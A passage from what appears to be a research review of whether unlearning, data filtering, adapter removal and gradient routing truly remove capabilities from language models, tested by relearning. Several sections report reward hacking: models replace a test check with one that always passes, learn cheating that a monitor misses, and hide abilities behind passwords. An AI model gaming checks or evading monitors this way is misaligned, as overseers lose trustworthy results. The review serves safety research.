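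The resistance also did not extend to biology. Five biology documents raised the refusal version's biology score from 26.2% to 44.8%, although five cybersecurity documents had barely changed its cybersecurity score. Dang and colleagues tried between 5 and 1,000 training documents and report that a small number on the forgotten subjects or related ones fully restored the knowledge. Training on Wikipedia text did not restore it.

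Some unlearned models may recover knowledge with even less fine-tuning, or none. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites one result in which a single fine-tuning step restored knowledge, and another in which storing the weights at lower numerical precision restored it without any training.

### Damage that looks like resistance

A model that has lost its general language ability will also do badly on a relearning test. To check for this, Ataee and Triantafillou compared the effects of unlearning on the target subject, on neighbouring subjects such as ordinary college biology, and on general text. They gave eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same relearning budget of five passes over 50 documents from the forget set.

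| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change to the model | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | at most 0.6 points |
| Large change on the target subject, little on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6 to 30 points |
| Severe damage to general text | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | at most 1.2 points |

The models in the top row had lost almost no ability, so there was little for them to regain. Those in the bottom row had fallen to chance on the hazardous questions, but had also lost most of their ability on neighbouring subjects, and their perplexity on general text had risen 100- to 1,000-fold. Models this damaged are not useful, so their resistance to relearning has little value.

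After training on 50 documents, the RMU model regained 27 points of accuracy and the Adaptive-RMU model regained 30. We estimate that this was all the accuracy they had lost, based on the relative falls that Ataee and Triantafillou report. Gradient ascent removed 55% of the original accuracy, which left the model at chance. If chance is 25%, the original accuracy was about 56%. RMU removed 48% of that, or 27 points, and Adaptive-RMU removed 54%, or 30 points.

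Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how far unlearning changed the model's sensitivity to its individual weights on text from the forget set. Models with larger changes tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65). Part of this is unavoidable, because a model that unlearning barely changed has little accuracy to regain. Even so, a large internal change does not mean the knowledge has gone.

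The TAR model in Che and colleagues' experiments recovered little, possibly because it was so damaged that it could barely write fluently. The model unlearned with gradient difference wrote just as badly, yet it went from 25% to 67%. A model unlearned with the same method regained almost nothing in Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments, but the two studies used different models, training settings and relearning budgets. Ataee and Triantafillou also say that a stronger attack would recover more from every model they tested, so the badly damaged models may have kept some of the knowledge too.

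### Methods that slow relearning

Some recent methods do slow relearning without ruining the model. Xiao and colleagues developed theirs after studying which parts of a model's activations unlearning changes. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along many others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components and that retraining mostly changes them back. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining reverses along a given direction is roughly

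1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant. Suppose cσ²T is 3 for a dominant component after some amount of retraining. About 95% of the change has then disappeared. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, only about 3% has.

They therefore designed MCU, a method that leaves out the dominant components when calculating what to change. They combined it with CIR (Sondej and Yang, 2025), which filters the dominant components out of each training update. The table shows results from the test with held-out questions. "MLP breaking" is an unlearning method that disrupts the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks. The last column shows results from a general knowledge test taken after the cyber unlearning.

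| Method | Cyber score, unlearned → retrained | Biology score, unlearned → retrained | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 52.8% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7% |

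General damage can't explain these results, because the two most resistant models kept almost all of their general knowledge. Most of the improvement on cybersecurity came from CIR, which lowered the retrained score from 55.8% to 37.2%. Adding MCU lowered it by another 5.6 points. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the unlearned and retrained scores, which MCU cut from 17.0 points to 5.7. This gap makes MCU look better than it is, because about half of the reduction comes from a higher score before retraining, when the model with CIR alone was below chance.

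To check whether the choice of components mattered, they left out the same number of middle-ranked or random ones instead. The cyber score after retraining was then about 37%, so the benefit seems to come from leaving out the dominant components.

Slower relearning does not mean the capability has been removed, since by the formula above, a hundred times as many steps would reverse 95% of the change along the low-variance direction too. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited retraining would not reliably restore these directions, because the updates from different examples tend to cancel out, but that argument rests on the same simplified model of training. They leave resistance to jailbreaks and to lower-precision storage for later work.

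Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* that earlier methods for removing toxic language made toxic text less likely but left it easy to recognise in the model's activations. Their method, REPO, trains a small classifier to distinguish toxic from harmless continuations by their activations, while training the model to make the two indistinguishable. They tested it by retraining the model on 10 toxic examples or on 1,000 harmless ones, and report that it resists relearning better than existing methods.

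This is weaker evidence about capabilities. The models were small, with at most about 2 billion parameters, and a tendency to write insults is very different from detailed knowledge of a subject. Another readout might also find toxicity that the classifier missed. Under Jain and colleagues' definition, one successful readout at any layer is enough to count a capability as present, so a convincing case for removal would require many kinds of readout to fail at many layers.

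### Knowledge left out of pretraining

The most reliable way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data as a safeguard for models whose weights are public. Teaching a filtered model the missing knowledge takes far more training than restoring knowledge removed by ordinary unlearning.

We would expect this because retraining an unlearned model only has to reverse a change that affects many facts at once. That is how five documents about computer security could restore a score in biology. A filtered model has no such change to reverse, so it has to learn each missing fact from data that contains it. A filtered model trained on 80% of the missing facts should still do badly on questions about the other 20%, except where it could work out the answers.

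Filtering therefore provides the control that relearning tests usually lack. If an unlearned model regains its score after 50 documents, and a filtered model of the same size needs 50,000 to reach that score, the unlearned model must have kept most of the knowledge. If both needed 50,000, unlearning would have worked about as well as leaving the material out of training. The comparison is fair only if the two models are otherwise similar, since a better model would learn faster from the same documents.

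A model trained on filtered data may still know more than its developer intended, because filters miss some documents and the model can piece together facts from permitted ones. It also keeps its general skills, so if it can understand a scientific paper, someone can put the missing information in the prompt without any training. Filtering is better suited to specialised knowledge than to broad skills, because a developer can leave out papers about a dangerous virus but could hardly leave out every text that helps a model plan or write code.

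Filtering's main practical drawback is that it has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help with a model that already exists. It also keeps the knowledge from every user, including those with a good reason to want it. Training methods that confine a capability to removable weights are appealing partly because they avoid this.

### Why detaching an adapter is different

Capabilities can return quickly after unlearning because it leaves the weights that support them largely in place. Unlearning adds a change meant to suppress a capability, and retraining only has to cancel enough of that change. Detaching an adapter instead removes a change, and nothing the adapter learned stays behind, so the unlearning results don't show that a capability removed this way will soon return.

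Suppose an adapter taught a model 2,000 facts that the starting model had never learned. After an operator detached the adapter, five documents would restore only the facts they contained, and perhaps a few that the model could infer from them. This case is closer to that of the filtered model. If the adapter had only made 2,000 known facts easier to recall, a few demonstrations might be enough to restore performance, as they were for the password-locked models.

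Methods that slow relearning change the weights that hold the capability. Detaching an adapter leaves the starting weights as they were, so a latent capability in those weights has no added protection against relearning unless the developer trained it in before attaching the adapter.

The unlearning results apply directly if an operator has merged the adapter into the model, kept no copy of the adapter or the original weights, and tries to train the capability away. The operator can't subtract the update exactly, and what the adapter taught may survive in the merged weights even if the model stops showing it.

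## What is left after the adapter is detached

Detaching an adapter leaves the original weights, which training never changed. Repeating the same training would therefore bring out the capability again. If an operator used 5,000 examples and two hours on one graphics processor, someone with the same weights, examples and equipment could recover the capability with at most that much data and time.

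Recovering the capability will often take less work than the original fine-tuning. If a copy of the adapter survives, someone only has to load it, and a file of a few dozen megabytes is easy to leave behind in a backup. If the training data survive, nobody has to write the examples again. Even a note of the training settings helps. Morris and colleagues used 21 training runs to choose the learning rate for each size of update, and someone who already knew the best rate would need only one run.

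The original training may also have been much longer than necessary. Lin and colleagues, for example, used a prompt to get most of the improvement in Llama 2's judged answer quality that post-training had produced. An operator might train an adapter on a million examples to bring out a capability that a paragraph of instructions would have brought out. A large training set is therefore poor evidence that a capability is hard to recover.

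Someone with fewer resources may have to spend more than the operator did, because the operator may have paid specialists to write the examples or generated them with a private model. A customer who can only send prompts can't repeat the training at all. The upper limit holds for people who have the weights and can get equivalent data. Anyone can get the weights of an openly released model.

If detaching the adapter restores the starting weights, the capability is as hard to bring out as it was before fine-tuning. The value of detaching therefore depends on how hard that was.

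### Checking that the old weights are back

To check that detaching the adapter restores the original model, an operator can compare the result with a copy saved before training. The two should match bit for bit unless the training also changed something outside the adapter, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers, which developers sometimes retrain when they add new tokens.

Merged adapters need more care to remove. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before, and Ilharco and colleagues proposed in 2022 to edit models by adding and subtracting these vectors. For a merged LoRA adapter the task vector is BA, so an operator who still has B and A can subtract it. But computers store weights to limited precision, so merging rounds W + BA, and subtracting BA may not restore the original weights W exactly.

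Merging an adapter into the weights and later subtracting it does very little harm if the merged model has the same precision as the original. Rounding moves each merged weight by at most half a step, where a step is the gap between adjacent representable numbers. Subtracting the adapter's update, BA, therefore gives a number within half a step of the old weight, and rounding again restores it. The exceptions are mainly weights that merging pushed into a range where the steps are wider.

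Subtracting the adapter restores the original weights less accurately if the operator merged it and then compressed the model to, say, 4 bits per weight. Suppose the values a weight can take are now 0.005 apart. A weight of 0.0112 to which the adapter adds 0.0005 becomes 0.0117, which rounds to 0.0100. Subtracting 0.0005 gives 0.0095, which differs from the original weight by 0.0017, more than three times the change the operator wanted to undo.

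Errors like these behave much like random noise and are unlikely to preserve a skill by themselves. But the operator no longer has the exact starting model and can't assume that the model left after detaching behaves the same way. Small numerical changes can matter. In one result that Ataee and Triantafillou cite, storing an unlearned model at lower precision restored the knowledge that had been removed. At ordinary precision the effect seems to be slight. Morris and colleagues used merged weights to generate answers and the separate adapter to calculate updates, and found a negligible difference between the two sets of predictions. An operator can avoid the problem by keeping the original weights and reloading them.

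### Training while the adapter was attached

Suppose an operator trains one adapter, then trains a second with the first still attached. Each adapted matrix is now

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Detaching the first adapter leaves W + B₂A₂, a combination that never occurred during training. The second adapter may have learned part of the first one's skill, so some of that skill may remain. It may also depend on the first adapter and work badly without it.

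In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a related case, measuring how much of a behaviour survives when two adapters are trained together and one is removed. The behaviour was reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Qwen3-8B had to solve Countdown puzzles by returning both a solution and the program that checks it, so it could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes. The starting model cheated on 4.7% of puzzles. The researchers froze its weights and used RL to train two adapters of equal size on every answer. After they removed one adapter, the model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles.

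The researchers then tried to confine the cheating to one adapter, which they planned to remove. A monitor flagged answers in which the check always passed. These answers updated only that adapter, while all other answers updated both adapters. With both attached, the model used always-passing checks on up to 38% of puzzles. After the researchers removed the first adapter, the model cheated on 1.6%, and it still scored about 16 points above the starting model on puzzles that left no room for cheating. When the researchers instead penalised flagged answers, the model learned a form of cheating that the monitor missed and used it on about 26% of puzzles.

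The cheating had also spread to other tasks, and removal reversed this too. On a set of programming problems, the model cheated 39.6% of the time with both adapters and 9.9% after removal, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. An operator who wants to remove one adapter and keep another therefore needs to control what each one learns during training. Removing both is simpler but loses any useful skill they had learned.

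Detaching an adapter can also bring back unwanted behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models doing coding tasks, with cheating in half of the records. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The untrained model cheated on about 30% of tasks, while the model with one adapter removed after selective training cheated on none. The remaining adapter must have kept cheating below its original rate. Detaching that adapter as well would restore the starting weights and the 30% cheating rate. The researchers ran each method only once, but the differences are large.

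The same experiment shows that a behaviour can pass from one model to another through written answers. With both adapters trained on all the records, removing either one left a model that cheated on about 80% of tasks when told to. A model trained only on the honest records cheated on about 30%, like the untrained model, so the tendency evidently came from the stronger models' answers.

The same could happen with an adapter's own output. If a firm trains its next model on 10,000 solutions written by an adapted model, the next model may acquire the skill, and detaching the adapter from the first model will not remove it. Even if the firm does no further training, somebody else can use the saved answers as demonstrations, which makes the skill easier to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one good demonstration to unlock a hidden coding ability. An operator who wants to undo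 an adapter's effects should therefore keep track of where its answers went.

### Adapters that unlocked, taught or did both

If the frozen weights are recovered intact and no copies or outputs have leaked, the effect of detaching the adapter depends on how it improved the model.

| What the adapter did | What detaching removes | What someone with the starting weights needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked an existing skill | the tendency to use it | a suitable prompt or a few examples |
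| Taught new information | the information | the same information from another source |
| Did both | the tendency and the information | little for the skill, and a source for the rest |

To build the adapter that finds security flaws in software, an operator might train it on 300 confidential documents about a client's network and examples of careful flaw reports. The model learns from the reports to apply what it already knew about programming errors, and it learns from the documents how the network works. After the operator detaches the adapter, someone with the starting weights may be able to restore the careful search for flaws with a page of instructions, but they can't recover the network's layout by prompting unless they already know it.

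Detaching the adapter would therefore protect the client's secrets well but do little to limit what the model could do to other people's software. The operator's announcement that the adapter's effects are undone would give the impression that the secrets are safe and the capability is gone.

The barrier is also easier to estimate for information than for skills. Donoway and colleagues write that a capability that must be taught has a higher and more predictable information barrier. An operator can work out roughly which documents an outsider lacks, but it is harder to predict whether someone will soon find a much better prompt for a latent skill.

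The adapter's training method gives a first guess about which case applies. An adapter trained with RL is more likely to have strengthened existing behaviour than one trained on a stronger model's answers. File size is a worse guide, since even a rank-1 adapter could store many new facts.

### When the starting model is a chat model

Suppose an operator trains the same maths adapter for a pretrained model and a chat model from the same family. The adapter raises the pretrained model's score from 25% to 75% and the chat model's from 72% to 78%. Detaching it lowers the first score by 50 points and the second by only 6. The operator can truthfully say that the adapter is gone in both cases, even though the chat model still scores 72% and the pretrained model only 25%.

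After the adapter is detached, more capabilities remain easy to elicit from a chat model than from a pretrained model. The chat model already follows instructions, so a plain request may be enough where the pretrained model would need a carefully built prompt or some training. It also tends to answer correctly more often, which gives RL more correct work to reward and so makes it easier to restart. The much shorter programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for post-trained models also suggest that these models' capabilities are easier to elicit.

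Post-training can also make a capability harder to reach. A chat model may refuse a request that a pretrained model would have continued. This mostly affects people who can only send prompts, since a short training run may remove the refusals, as it did for Hofstätter and colleagues' locked coding model. RL may also have narrowed the range of problems the model can solve given many tries. An operator should therefore test the model that remains rather than rely on results from the pretrained model it came from.

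### A recovery test

The most direct way to find out what remains is to try to recover it. The operator first scores the starting model and the adapted model on the same questions, checking that the starting model isn't losing marks merely because of its layout or the sampling settings. The operator then tries to close the gap without the adapter, beginning with the cheapest methods:

- prompts, including ones with worked examples, and several sampled answers per question
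- steering vectors, which require access to the model's activations
- training on 10, 50, 250 and 1,000 examples, with new adapters and with all the weights

The training examples must not contain the answers to the test questions. For each budget, the operator should try several training settings and report the most successful one, because someone who wanted the capability would also keep the best result. In the larger experiments in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, for example, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) fine-tune each model on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, from each subject they removed, and report the point in training at which the model best predicts new text on that subject.

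Suppose the starting model scores 20%, the adapted model 80%, and the starting model reaches 74% after retraining on 50 examples. The retraining has recovered

(74 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 90%

of the gap. If the questions are multiple-choice with five options, 20% is what guessing would give, so nobody could have seen from the starting score that the capability was there.

With 200 test questions, chance alone could move the 74% score by about six points either way. The share recovered could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, even if the other two scores were exact. Repeating the training with different sets of 50 examples would show whether the result depends on which examples were chosen.

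This result may be enough to answer the operator's practical question. Fifty examples restore most of what the adapter added, so detaching it offers little protection from anyone who can write 50 examples and train the model. To find out why recovery took so few examples, the operator needs a control, a similar model that never had the capability. If the control reaches only 26% after the same 50 examples and needs 20,000 to reach 74%, the starting model must already have had most of the skill. If the control also reaches 74% after 50 examples, the task is quick to learn.

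Keeping the 50 examples private will probably help only if they taught the model the task and outsiders can't easily write similar ones. A recovery curve can rise steeply, then level off well below 80%, which suggests that the adapter both unlocked a skill and taught something the examples don't contain.

An operator who can't afford to pretrain a control could use a smaller pair of models or an invented task of similar difficulty, though either makes the comparison less exact. If no method recovers the capability, the operator should report the methods tried and the resources used. "We recovered 5% of the gap with up to 1,000 examples" is useful, though more examples might change the result.

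Developers have fine-tuned models with much larger budgets to decide whether to release them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before the company published its weights. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating threats and used RL to train the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises in a coding environment. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the "High" risk level in the company's framework. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

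Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how capable the model could become, regardless of whether training unlocked old abilities or taught new ones. That question makes sense for a developer who can't take the weights back after release. Their work doesn't measure the least training needed to reach a capability, and better training methods could later raise their estimate of the model's potential. An operator deciding whether detaching the adapter is an adequate safeguard needs results from small amounts of training as well as large ones.

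### Keeping a capability in separable weights

Detaching a component would be much more effective if the remaining weights had never learned the capability. Developers can prevent a model from learning it by filtering the pretraining data, but they then need to train a second model for any users who should have the capability. Several groups have tried to get versions with and without the capability from one training run by controlling which part of the network learns it.

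In ordinary training, each piece of text produces a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how much to change each weight. Text about viruses may change any weight in the model, so knowledge about viruses spreads throughout it. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed setting parts of the gradient to zero, or scaling them down, depending on the text. They added new neurons to the model, directed what it learned from chosen text towards those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training.

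They first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model that they trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. To test the removal, they retrained the model on 64 such stories. When every forest story in the training data had a label, filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did about as well as RMU after a correction for the general damage it caused. When some labels were missing, routing beat filtering.

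They also trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the chosen neurons damaged the model's predictions on all text, so they repaired it with a little general training, then retrained it on two documents about hazardous biology. Its perplexity on such text was still about 20% above the original level, compared with 3% on general text. Some of the virology knowledge was gone, but retraining on two documents is a very mild test.

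In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia text, divided into three groups. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology.

| Training text | Parts of the model in use | Parts that training updates |
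|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | all | biology part only |
| Labelled as another subject | all except the biology part | all except the biology part |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

The method in the second row trains the rest of the model to work without the biology part. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the biology part to zero. They then fine-tuned all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other text, and measured how long the model took to match a model trained on all of Wikipedia at predicting biology articles.

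| How they removed biology | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU unlearning | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million biology tokens. Relearning took about two-thirds as much biology text after masking and about a tenth as much after RMU. By this measure, the model with its biology part zeroed had to relearn most of the subject.

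Masking made training about 5% less efficient and left the model slightly worse on general text. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models that were equally good on general text, its relearning curve eventually merged with that of the model filtered only for biology articles. The safest conclusion is therefore that masking resists relearning about as well as filtering does. The models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities, so the evidence is limited to how well they predict text.

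Masking's main advantage over filtering appears when labels are missing. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part of the network, the model knew about as much Spanish as a normally trained model would learn from 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They suggest that once the Spanish part has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled Spanish. Their gradient measurements support this, but Ward, Hu and colleagues did not see such a clear separation between their two adapters in exploratory tests.

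Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer during pretraining, and an operator can switch modules on or off for different users. They compared it with LoRA adapters trained on top of a frozen model that had seen none of the restricted subjects.

This comparison resembles the recovery test described above. In a small model trained on children's stories, the researchers switched off the adapters or modules for some topics and fine-tuned the rest for 75 steps on 128 stories from each topic. A score of 1 means the model predicts stories on the switched-off topics as well as a model trained on everything. A score of 0.8 means it predicts them as well as that model did after 80% of its training.

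| How they removed the topics | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, modules off | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA, adapters off | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning by MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores start high because all children's stories have a lot in common. With the adapters off, the LoRA model gained about as much from fine-tuning as the filtered model (0.08 compared with 0.09). The LoRA model's scores were lower throughout, partly because its frozen weights had received less general training. The unlearned model gained 0.14 and almost caught up with the model trained on everything.

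This result agrees with the argument from frozen weights. The model had learned the restricted topics only through the adapters, so switching them off left nothing of those topics to recover. To test an adapter that unlocks a skill, researchers could repeat the experiment with the restricted topics included in pretraining. They would hide the model's ability on those topics, train an adapter to bring it out, detach the adapter, and compare how quickly this model and the filtered model regain the ability when retrained. If the adapter had only unlocked the ability, the model pretrained on those topics should recover much faster.

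Roland and colleagues also found a weakness in ordinary adapters when labels are incomplete. They labelled only half the data for an 800-million-parameter model and treated the rest as general text, except in GRAM, where unlabelled text updated every module. On the subjects they meant to remove, the LoRA and filtered models both scored 0.85, while GRAM scored 0.60. The starting weights, which were meant to lack the restricted subjects, had learned them from the unlabelled half. Detaching the adapter from such a model would restore the original weights exactly, but those weights would still have much of the capability.

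GRAM and filtering gave similar results in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and with both, the restricted subjects became harder to recover as the models grew. But the amount of text used for recovery was fixed, so it was a smaller share of what the larger models had been trained on. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data could partly recover the subjects even from a filtered model. Anyone who obtains the removed module can switch it back on and restore its subject, so the developer has to guard that file as carefully as a full model.

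These methods also require the developer to choose the restricted subjects before pretraining, and they work best when a subject overlaps little with others. Later training could undo some of the separation, and Roland and colleagues don't yet know how instruction tuning or RL would affect it. If a developer post-trains a model with its virology module switched on, the shared weights may learn some virology from the model's own answers. Switching the module off afterwards would not remove that knowledge, just as removing one of two jointly trained adapters left much of the cheating in place.
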